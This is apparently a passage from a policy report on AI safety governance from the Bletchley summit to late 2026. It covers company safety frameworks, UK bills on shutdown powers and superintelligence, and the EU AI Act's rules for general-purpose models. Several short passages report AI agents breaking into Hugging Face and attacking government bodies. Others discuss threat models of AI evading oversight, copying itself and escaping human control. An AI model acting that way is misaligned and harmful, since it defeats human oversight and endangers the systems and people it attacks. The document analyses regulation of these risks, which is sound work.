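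On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Most reports gave the number of signatories as 60, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, from both houses at Westminster and the devolved legislatures. The signatories accused the company of breaking paragraph VIII, on involving outsiders, calling this "a troubling breach of trust". They wanted Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name each model's testers and say when they tested it.

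Google DeepMind denied any breach. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested the model, but did not say when. In evidence to Parliament, PauseAI UK (2026) cited TIME as confirming that DeepMind gave the institute no access before release.

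The politicians were right that the public could use the model for weeks before they could read about the tests. It is harder to say whether Google broke its promise, because paragraph VIII has no deadline and the commitments call for outside testing only "as appropriate". A regulator or a court could have settled the meaning of "deploy", but the politicians could only write to the company.

Other companies used similar leeway. Nolan reports that researchers criticised Meta's Llama 4 model card as too brief, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments cover frontier models only, and each company decides which of its models qualify.

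### Safeguards that a company may decline to use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes safeguards in detail without obliging the company to use them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the April 2025 version in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They classified passages by how strongly each constrains the people it addresses. They distinguished "requests", which people can work around, as with a sign asking them to keep out, from "demands", which people cannot work around, and found no demands in the framework.

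The procedure starts with tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards if a model reaches a level that OpenAI calls "High" or "Critical". The chief executive or a designee may approve or reject the recommendation, or decide without consulting the group. The board can reverse the decision, but the framework does not require it to.

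Another clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a similarly dangerous system. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions have some substance, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

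Some of the paper's argument is overstated. Coggins and colleagues infer from OpenAI's deletion of the "Medium" capability category that the company "encourages" the release of models with those capabilities, which seems too strong a conclusion. They also say that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board's safety committee, but he had left it in September 2024. And any voluntary policy would fail a test that requires guarantees. Their reading of the chain of command does not depend on these points. Even if OpenAI follows every recommendation its advisers make, the framework does not require it to follow any of them.

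### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had gone further than most companies by committing, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

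Anthropic reasoned that a developer who stopped alone would leave AI development to others with weaker safeguards, which could make the world less safe. It also cited slow government action. It offered published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports in place of the old promise.

The reasoning is coherent, and it supports a rule that binds all developers at once. But if each company will stop only when it is comfortably ahead, none will stop in a close race, which is the situation people had wanted the pledge for. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry.

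The change may not have broken the Seoul commitments. It is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the thresholds, but signatories could revise their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic gave its reasons. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic still ranked first in the institute's index, with a C+, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

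### A treaty built on a different frame

While governments were issuing declarations at the summits, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, was finishing a treaty. It adopted the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and opened it for signature that September. The first signatories included the European Union, Britain, the United States and Israel. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

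The convention places legal duties on the states that ratify it. They must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

The convention exempts much of what worries people about frontier AI. States need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights. A state may either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". No international court hears complaints, and the parties report to one another.

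The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. No signatory ratified it in the first year after it opened, even though Britain and the United States had signed within months of the Seoul summit. The convention is the most advanced international treaty on AI, but its content comes from framing AI as a rights issue, so it is weak evidence that warnings of catastrophe produce law.

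### The danger returns in September 2026

Catastrophic risk returned to international diplomacy through security bodies and direct talks between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. On 23 September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the United Nations Security Council and, according to the Associated Press, warned it about the risks of AI. The briefing imposed no duties on member states. The Council can impose duties on all of them through a resolution, but the United States and China can each veto one.

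Two days later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Reuters reported that the Chinese statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Seven months earlier, both governments had signed a statement at New Delhi that did not mention risk. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between the two summits, but the timing alone does not prove that it changed their minds.

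An incident channel could be useful even if neither government trusts the other, since each has reason to find out quickly whether an attack came from a runaway system or an enemy. The channel would not require any developer to test a model or delay its release.

### Whether declarations prepare law or replace it

The company frameworks are better evidence that voluntary pledges prepared the way for binding rules. Stelling and colleagues point out that the European Union's Code of Practice asks signatories for such frameworks and that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish them. In California, a company can now be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Legislators could write these duties knowing that a dozen companies had already produced the documents.

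The summits were only partly responsible for company safety policies and the laws that followed. Anthropic published its policy before the Bletchley summit. European negotiators settled the AI Act's main rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, and California's SB 1047, as introduced in February 2024, would have required a written safety protocol. The Seoul summit may have led more companies to adopt such policies and made later laws easier to accept, but work on both had already begun.

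The argument that company pledges replaced government rules starts from the thresholds that 27 governments planned at Seoul. Their proposals never appeared in a later declaration, so only the companies' own thresholds remained. Coggins and colleagues repeat a suggestion that companies may regulate themselves to avoid regulation by others, which would make the Seoul pledge a form of strategic accommodation. The later weakening of promises is consistent with this, but equally consistent with companies having meant what they signed in 2024 and then found it too expensive.

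To show that pledges displaced legislation, one would need a government that planned to legislate and dropped the plan because the pledges seemed sufficient. The summit texts contain no such case, and changes of government and summit host explain the retreat from thresholds at least as well. Britain, the United States, China, South Korea and the European Union all signed at Bletchley but have since taken very different paths on binding law. Signing cannot explain those differences, so researchers have to look to domestic politics for the causes.

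On the acceptance scale, Bletchley rates as acceptance in words, and Seoul as acceptance in institutions for the governments that founded or expanded safety institutes. The Paris and New Delhi declarations dropped the safety framing without rejecting it. The US–China dialogue will count as an institution if the meetings continue. On the binding scale, all four declarations rate "nothing", and the company commitments remain a voluntary pledge. The Council of Europe's convention is closest to "bill proposed" until enough governments ratify it.

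## Britain from the Bletchley summit to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain accepted the AI safety framing earlier than most governments and founded one of the best-known public bodies for testing frontier models. Three years later, in December 2026, it still had no law requiring developers to prevent a catastrophe. The closest provision was a clause about AI agents in an unfinished cyber security bill.

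### Sunak's institute

In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this yet. He also said that because developers were competing to build the best models quickly, governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

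Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money. But he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

It was reasonable to put research before legislation, because the institute's findings could inform a good law. In February 2024 the government conceded that every country would have to legislate on AI once the risks were better understood. However, it never said how much understanding would be enough, so the same argument could justify waiting in any later year.

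### Labour's promise

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, its commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, was more cautious. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and none of the bills it listed was on AI.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. He planned to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and to make the institute independent of ministers. The law would largely have codified what companies had already agreed to do, but no bill appeared. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle wanted a more comprehensive bill, which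 would also cover copyright and take at least another year.

Adding copyright to the bill made it harder to pass, because AI developers and the creative industries were already fighting over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that this dispute had dominated the last stage of a separate data bill, which the Commons and Lords kept sending back to each other. Kyle moved to another department in September 2025. Keir Starmer's government never introduced the comprehensive bill, and Andy Burnham, who succeeded him as prime minister in 2026, did not revive it.

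Kyle had also renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on cyber attacks, weapons and crime. Ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study whether people could lose control of AI, so the new name changed how the government presented the work more than it changed the work on catastrophic risk.

### What the institute can do without legal powers

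No statute gives the institute power over developers. It can test any publicly available model, publish research and advise ministers. It needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model, study a version without safeguards or see internal records. It cannot require a company to fix the problems it finds or to wait for its results before releasing a model.

Britain's AI Safety Institute has depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Leading developers agreed at Bletchley that governments should test new models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet let the institute do so. Access had improved by late 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The later dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how little outsiders could learn about these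 arrangements.

There is a decent case for keeping the testing voluntary. Companies that cooperate willingly may share more than a statute would require, while a legal duty may lead them to share only the minimum and consult lawyers before providing more. Cooperation also gives companies free expert testing and a better reputation. But cooperation is likely to be least dependable when a test would delay a valuable release.

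Companies may also cooperate because they expect a law if they don't. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, relied on that expectation in the summer of 2026, when he said legislation could follow if voluntary testing failed. Companies had reason to doubt the threat after two years of postponed bills.

The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko wanted to end the dependence on goodwill. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, he proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for the institute, citing the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. By then, people who wanted a British law on frontier AI were focusing mainly on this bill.

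### How AI entered a cyber security bill

The UK government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025. Its *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* page describes the bill as a reform of 2018 regulations that protect services such as electricity, water and the National Health Service. The bill extends those regulations to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Under the bill, firms must report serious attacks within 24 hours and face larger fines for breaking the rules.

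None of this concerned the development of frontier models. In the January 2026 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, Narayan praised the institute's work on AI agents but said "the scope of the Bill is tight". He wanted it to cover only essential services whose failure could threaten lives.

In May, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to widen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with an amendment that would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Only 11 of the 650 MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but they were an unusually mixed group politically, including the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the Conservatives George Freeman and Desmond Swayne. The campaign group ControlAI also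 backed the amendment, but the government did not.

In August, Tim Clement-Jones and Beeban Kidron proposed a more detailed version in the House of Lords, printed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Operators would have to install equipment that made a shutdown possible and rehearse for emergencies, and those who didn't could face up to two years in prison. A minister who ordered a shutdown would have to explain it to Parliament within seven days.

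Shutdown powers would be of limited use if Britain acted alone, because it could not reach a model running in an American data centre. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argued that they would still help if attackers used British data centres or if somebody developed a dangerous system in Britain. Mark Boost, who runs a British cloud company, said in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that the country also needed to rely less on foreign technology, a change from which his company would profit.

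Kidron also proposed a stricter rule that would require proof that certain AI products could not cross a set of "red lines", such as evading human oversight, copying themselves autonomously or helping hostile groups to develop biological weapons. The institute would have to approve each of these products before anyone could offer it in Britain. This would have been a constraining rule and very demanding, because tests can rarely prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

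Kidron had to express these fears in the language of a cyber bill. Her red line on self-improvement, for instance, applied only where self-improvement created "a risk to the authenticity and integrity of the processed data". The scheme also covered only "relevant digital services", and she used another amendment to find out whether chatbots counted.

In September the government refused to bring AI developers into the bill and rejected the shutdown power. But Howse (2026) reported on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

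### The superintelligence bill and the human rights committee

Sobel introduced his own bill that month, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) gives the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities".

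The bill defines superintelligence by what it could do to the authorities, which avoids an argument about what intelligence is. But nobody can be sure that a system meets this definition until someone has built it, so the bill also lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system. In practice, these restrictions would matter more than the ban on superintelligence, and they would affect systems that are not superintelligent.

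The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on 13 November. It did not have government support, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without it, though they can still put pressure on ministers.

On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broader AI bill and a single AI regulator, citing the scale and seriousness of the threat that AI systems pose to human rights. Campaigners focused on extinction and those focused on rights now both wanted legislation, but of different kinds. A bill broad enough to satisfy both groups would risk repeating Kyle's experience with copyright.

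### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

Narayan gave his fullest defence of inaction at the Labour conference in late September. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. The country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and he claimed that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

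Breese quotes lawyers who did not accept the legal claim. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. If it trains on other people's work without permission, the owners may sue, but it is unlikely to be committing a crime.

Even if Narayan had been right about copyright, his argument would have missed the main danger. The models that worried Parliament came from American companies, and British people and businesses were already using them. A law that discourages training in Britain does little about models trained abroad and sold in Britain. In Getty Images' case against the AI company Stability AI, for example, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

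### The October clause

The government changed course within a month. On 19 October it proposed adding a clause on AI to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the clause as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and then write the detailed rules in secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely than a bill.

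Accounts of the clause differ considerably. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. She argued that if an energy company used a model, both the model and its developer could fall within the bill as a "critical supplier". She also objected that the government had introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine it.

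Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a much narrower power, which would let the government gather information when an incident resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. It would not cover an agent that misbehaved without causing an incident, and companies could choose whether to report such near misses. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial reason to want wider rules. Smith was criticising the clause and had reason to stress how far it could reach. Since the detailed rules do not exist yet, each may be describing a version that ministers could adopt.

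The Lords added the clause, and MPs debated it in late November. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of an incident it would cover. According to Miller, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. That was a poor answer, given that the government had proposed the power itself, and it suggests that ministers had agreed on the need to act before deciding how to use the power.

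### Burnham's warning

On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, announced disruption to its online services and later confirmed a cyber attack. On 29 November the institute wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that, although it remained highly uncertain, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* cites the institute's research showing that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling in under five months.

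Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he said AI was at a "tipping point". He also said that the speed and nature of the attack on the department indicated the use of AI tools, although IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) notes that this was an assessment, not a completed forensic finding.

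No British prime minister had accepted the safety frame so fully. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he proposed:

- an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse
- a Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair
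- £500 million for testing frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils
- help from the institute for companies that want independent testing, and for other countries

He asked companies to be transparent but did not announce a law requiring it. Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

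The government promised to pass the cyber bill, which was still before Parliament at the start of December. It also promised another amendment, committing the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The attack had just hit a government department. As Miller described it, the AI clause might not have applied to the attack either, because criminals who use AI tools on purpose have not lost control of them.

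### Why Britain waited

#### Fear of losing access or investment

Britain has no developer of its own that competes with the leading American ones, and the institute needs those companies' consent for its most useful work. A company that disliked a British law could cooperate less, release its models later in Britain or invest elsewhere. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union.

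These numbers only modestly support the fear. Britain had no frontier AI law, so no such law can have caused its delays. The European Union has one, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. Other European rules, such as those on privacy, may explain some of that difference.

The October clause shows that the fear did not stop ministers from seeking power over foreign companies, though it may have influenced what they asked for. A duty to answer questions after an incident gives a developer much less reason to avoid Britain than the pre-release approval Kidron proposed.

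#### Alignment with Washington

The Guardian's February 2025 report is direct evidence for this explanation, although it relied on unnamed sources. That month Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. But the explanation can't account for Sunak's decision not to legislate in 2023, because the Biden administration was itself warning about AI risks at the time.

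The timing of the October clause is compatible with British alignment with the United States. The United States had agreed with China in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, so a British clause on the same subject was less likely to annoy Washington than it would have been a year earlier. But ministers had also just seen several incidents at American companies, which could have persuaded them even if Washington's position had not changed.

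#### New ministers and departments

Britain had three technology secretaries between the Bletchley summit and the end of 2025. Burnham's government then abolished the technology department, and the bill moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Changes like these can easily end a plan that exists only as a draft, and Kyle's departure probably hurt his own draft plan.

But reorganisation did not prevent action in 2026. The bill's new department proposed 64 government amendments. Narayan had worked on AI as a junior minister before he joined the Cabinet, so the change of policy in October did not require a new minister. Burnham told MPs that others had to persuade him to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and that he was extremely relieved they had.

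#### A sincere belief that existing law was enough

Ministers often said that existing rules already applied to AI. A written answer of February 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety laws among them. That is a fair point for many uses of AI. A biased hiring system, for example, may break equality law whatever technology it uses.

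The belief is less plausible for frontier models. None of the laws listed was written to stop an AI agent from escaping human control, and Labour had won an election on a promise of new legislation. The government conceded that existing law left at least one gap when it sought a new power in October. Perhaps ministers believed until that autumn that the gap was unimportant. Narayan's argument from copyright is weak, and looks more like a justification found after the decision.

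Ministers were also willing to pass binding rules for AI when the harm was more familiar. De Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* that ministers took a power in March 2026 to change online safety law to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Those rules could affect American companies. This counts against any explanation that Britain avoids AI legislation in general.

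Ministers seem to have let each plan lapse mainly because they did not want to burden the companies they depended on. Until early 2025 their main concern was access and investment, and afterwards Washington's hostility to AI regulation gave them another reason. Changes of minister also made the plans easier to drop. The government's internal papers might show a different balance of reasons.

### Whether security succeeded where safety had failed

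The government offered nothing binding when the subject was AI safety, and then proposed a clause in a bill about cyber security. The shift from safety to security framing may not fully explain this change, because the sponsors of the other proposals before Parliament in 2026 also used the language of security.

| Proposal | When it would apply | Government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | During development | No support |
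| Red lines | Before release in Britain | Refused in September to bring AI developers into the bill |
| Shutdown powers | During an emergency | Rejected |
| AI clause | After an incident, on the narrower description | Proposed it |

Sobel's ban refers to the security of the United Kingdom, and Kidron rewrote her red lines to suit a bill about networks, but neither persuaded the government. The measure that ministers chose acts latest and requires the least of developers, at least as Miller describes it. That light burden may explain its success better than its language does.

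The security frame helped in practice because the cyber bill was already before Parliament and could include an extra clause, while campaigners for a separate AI bill had been waiting for parliamentary time since 2024. The clause uses both frames, since "loss of oversight or control" is an idea from AI safety.

A rival explanation is that incidents led to the clause. Miller writes that many people see the Hugging Face break-in as the reason for it. Yet in September, two months after the break-in, the government refused to include AI developers. By mid-October, newspapers had also reported that AI agents had attacked or tried to attack government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about extinction. Together, these events may have persuaded ministers after the break-in alone had not.

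On the acceptance scale, Britain has been at *accepted in institutions* since November 2023, and Burnham's committee and spending have strengthened that acceptance. On the binding scale, it is at *bill proposed*. If the clause only required information about incidents, it would mostly codify existing practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in the summer of 2026 without a British law. It would be a constraining rule if ministers used it to inspect companies and order tests, as Smith expects.

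## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

When governments met at Bletchley in November 2023, the European Union was already negotiating the final text of its AI Act. Campaigners in Brussels therefore had an existing bill that could include their proposals, which campaigners in Britain later struggled to find. The European Commission had not designed the Act to address risks as severe as biological attacks and loss of human control, but it now requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce them.

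### From uses to models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal borrowed its method from product safety law, under which manufacturers of lifts or toys must show that their products meet requirements before selling them. It sorted AI systems by intended use, banned a few uses and required checks on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. American technology companies soon began lobbying to reduce these obligations, according to documents described in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence.

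Sorting AI systems by use works badly for a model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which can write a poem or rank job applicants. Its developer could say it had not made a hiring tool, and a small firm that turned the model into one could say it had no way to inspect the model. National governments, which amend bills through the Council of the European Union, began drafting provisions on "general-purpose AI" in 2022 and were considering model developers' obligations before ChatGPT was released.

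OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the question urgent. Cicero's *AI Act* notes that the European Parliament revised the proposal on 14 June 2023 in reaction to the growing use of general-purpose models. Parliament wanted every developer of a "foundation model", then the usual term for a large model that others adapt to many uses, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. The list of risks, most of which came from the rights frame, covered health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

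Some members were also thinking about larger dangers. In April 2023 a dozen of those working on the bill, including its lead negotiators Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, answered an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They disagreed with the letter's more alarmist statements but promised rules tailored to foundation models.

### The dispute over foundation models

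Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before it becomes law. By autumn 2023, their negotiators were discussing a graduated approach, with heavier duties for models that could have more impact. At a technical meeting in November, France and Germany led opposition to any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's team walked out. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner recalled putting the bill's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" as he left the room.

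On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing a code of conduct in place of rules in the Act. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises the proposal. Developers would publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of studies on bias, and a European body would write guidelines. Authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". TechInformed quotes their argument that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

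Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, had made the same argument two days earlier. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), he compared a model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language.

The comparison is partly right, since much of the harm from a model does depend on its use. However, a model may be able to carry out an attack by itself or explain how to make a pathogen, which a programming language cannot do, and its developer can test for such abilities before anyone else builds on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* added that companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models directly. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* pointed out that the exemption would subject small businesses that built applications to government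 rules while letting a handful of large developers regulate themselves.

#### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies, chiefly Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Mistral was founded only that April and had 22 employees, but its representatives met a senior Commission official within about two months and also dined with President Emmanuel Macron. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha asked governments to regulate applications rather than models, a position the joint paper later took.

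The companies probably influenced the paper, given its timing and the argument it shares with them. But the governments might have rejected Parliament's rules anyway, because France and Germany had their own reasons to want national AI champions.

In 2022 Cédric O, then the French minister for digital affairs and later a lobbyist for Mistral, said that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from America. By 2023 he was helping to organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger competitiveness. He may have changed his mind after seeing Parliament's draft, but he had also become a shareholder in a company that the draft would bind, so his earlier statement was a poor guide to what he would support later.

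#### The compromise

The two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* explains that the deal divided general-purpose models into two classes, whereas the French and German paper had wanted a single class under self-regulation. All developers would have to provide certain information, and developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test for dangers and reduce them.

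Parliament had kept binding rules for models, but the three governments had greatly reduced how many companies had to follow the demanding ones. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time, and negotiators had deleted most of the requirements Parliament wanted for other developers, including checks on fundamental rights.

Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's head, Jonas Andrulis, said it was "fine" after late improvements. Both were comparing the Act with Parliament's stricter draft, so their remarks do not show that they had wanted a law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in March 2025 Mensch still thought the Act premature, although he considered regulation "in a workable state".

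### The duties and the threshold

The Act calls a risk systemic if it is specific to the most capable models, could seriously affect the EU market or society, and could spread widely through products built on those models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This list combines the safety and rights framings.

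| Article | Whom it concerns | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Models with systemic risk | Sets the test for which models belong in this class |
| 52 | Their developers | They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that they will, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk |
| 53 | All developers of general-purpose models | They must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
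| 54 | Developers outside the EU | They must appoint a representative inside it |
| 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware |

Developers of openly released models escape some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

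A model falls into the higher class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of pieces of text in the training data. A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, would need about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it.

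Developers can calculate this measure before training starts, but it tracks the computation used in training rather than how dangerous the model is. A better training method can give a smaller model the same abilities, and a very large model may be harmless. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or add a model to the class on other grounds, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The rule's text has not changed, but it now covers many more models because developers have trained larger ones.

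A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the Act does not require developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

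### What OpenAI asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the United States Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the warning. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) then published documents showing what the company had requested in private.

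Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper in which it described its safety measures as "industry-leading" and argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. In March 2023, it demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features at another meeting.

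Perrigo compared these requests with Parliament's version of June 2023, which was not yet law. The Act as adopted also met most of them.

| Request in the 2022 paper | Result in the adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Met: models have their own chapter, and a system becomes high-risk only through its use |
| Drop an amendment making generative AI high-risk if its output could pass for human work | Met: the Act requires labels instead |
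| Allow quick safety updates without a long official assessment | Largely met: models need no approval, and high-risk systems need no new check for changes assessed in advance |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Largely met: the Act exempts many systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks |

OpenAI also told Perrigo that it had supported the separate category for foundation models. But these results do not prove that its lobbying worked, because Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments and there were good reasons to accept some of them. For example, few people would think that software for drafting a job description needs the same checks as software for choosing whom to hire.

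The private requests were also compatible with Altman's public position, because a company can want strict rules for future models that might cause a catastrophe and still object to strict rules for GPT-3. OpenAI made the requests before Altman took that position publicly, so it may have changed its mind by 2023.

OpenAI objected to a badly drawn category, but it also offered its existing precautions as a reason to avoid legal duties. It could have asked the EU to make those precautions compulsory for everyone. A Commission source told Perrigo that at the first meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like." Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now interpreted the later paper as a request to trust the company to regulate itself. That interpretation seems largely right for 2022, when OpenAI wanted to keep control over how it applied its safety measures.

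### Who signed the Code of Practice

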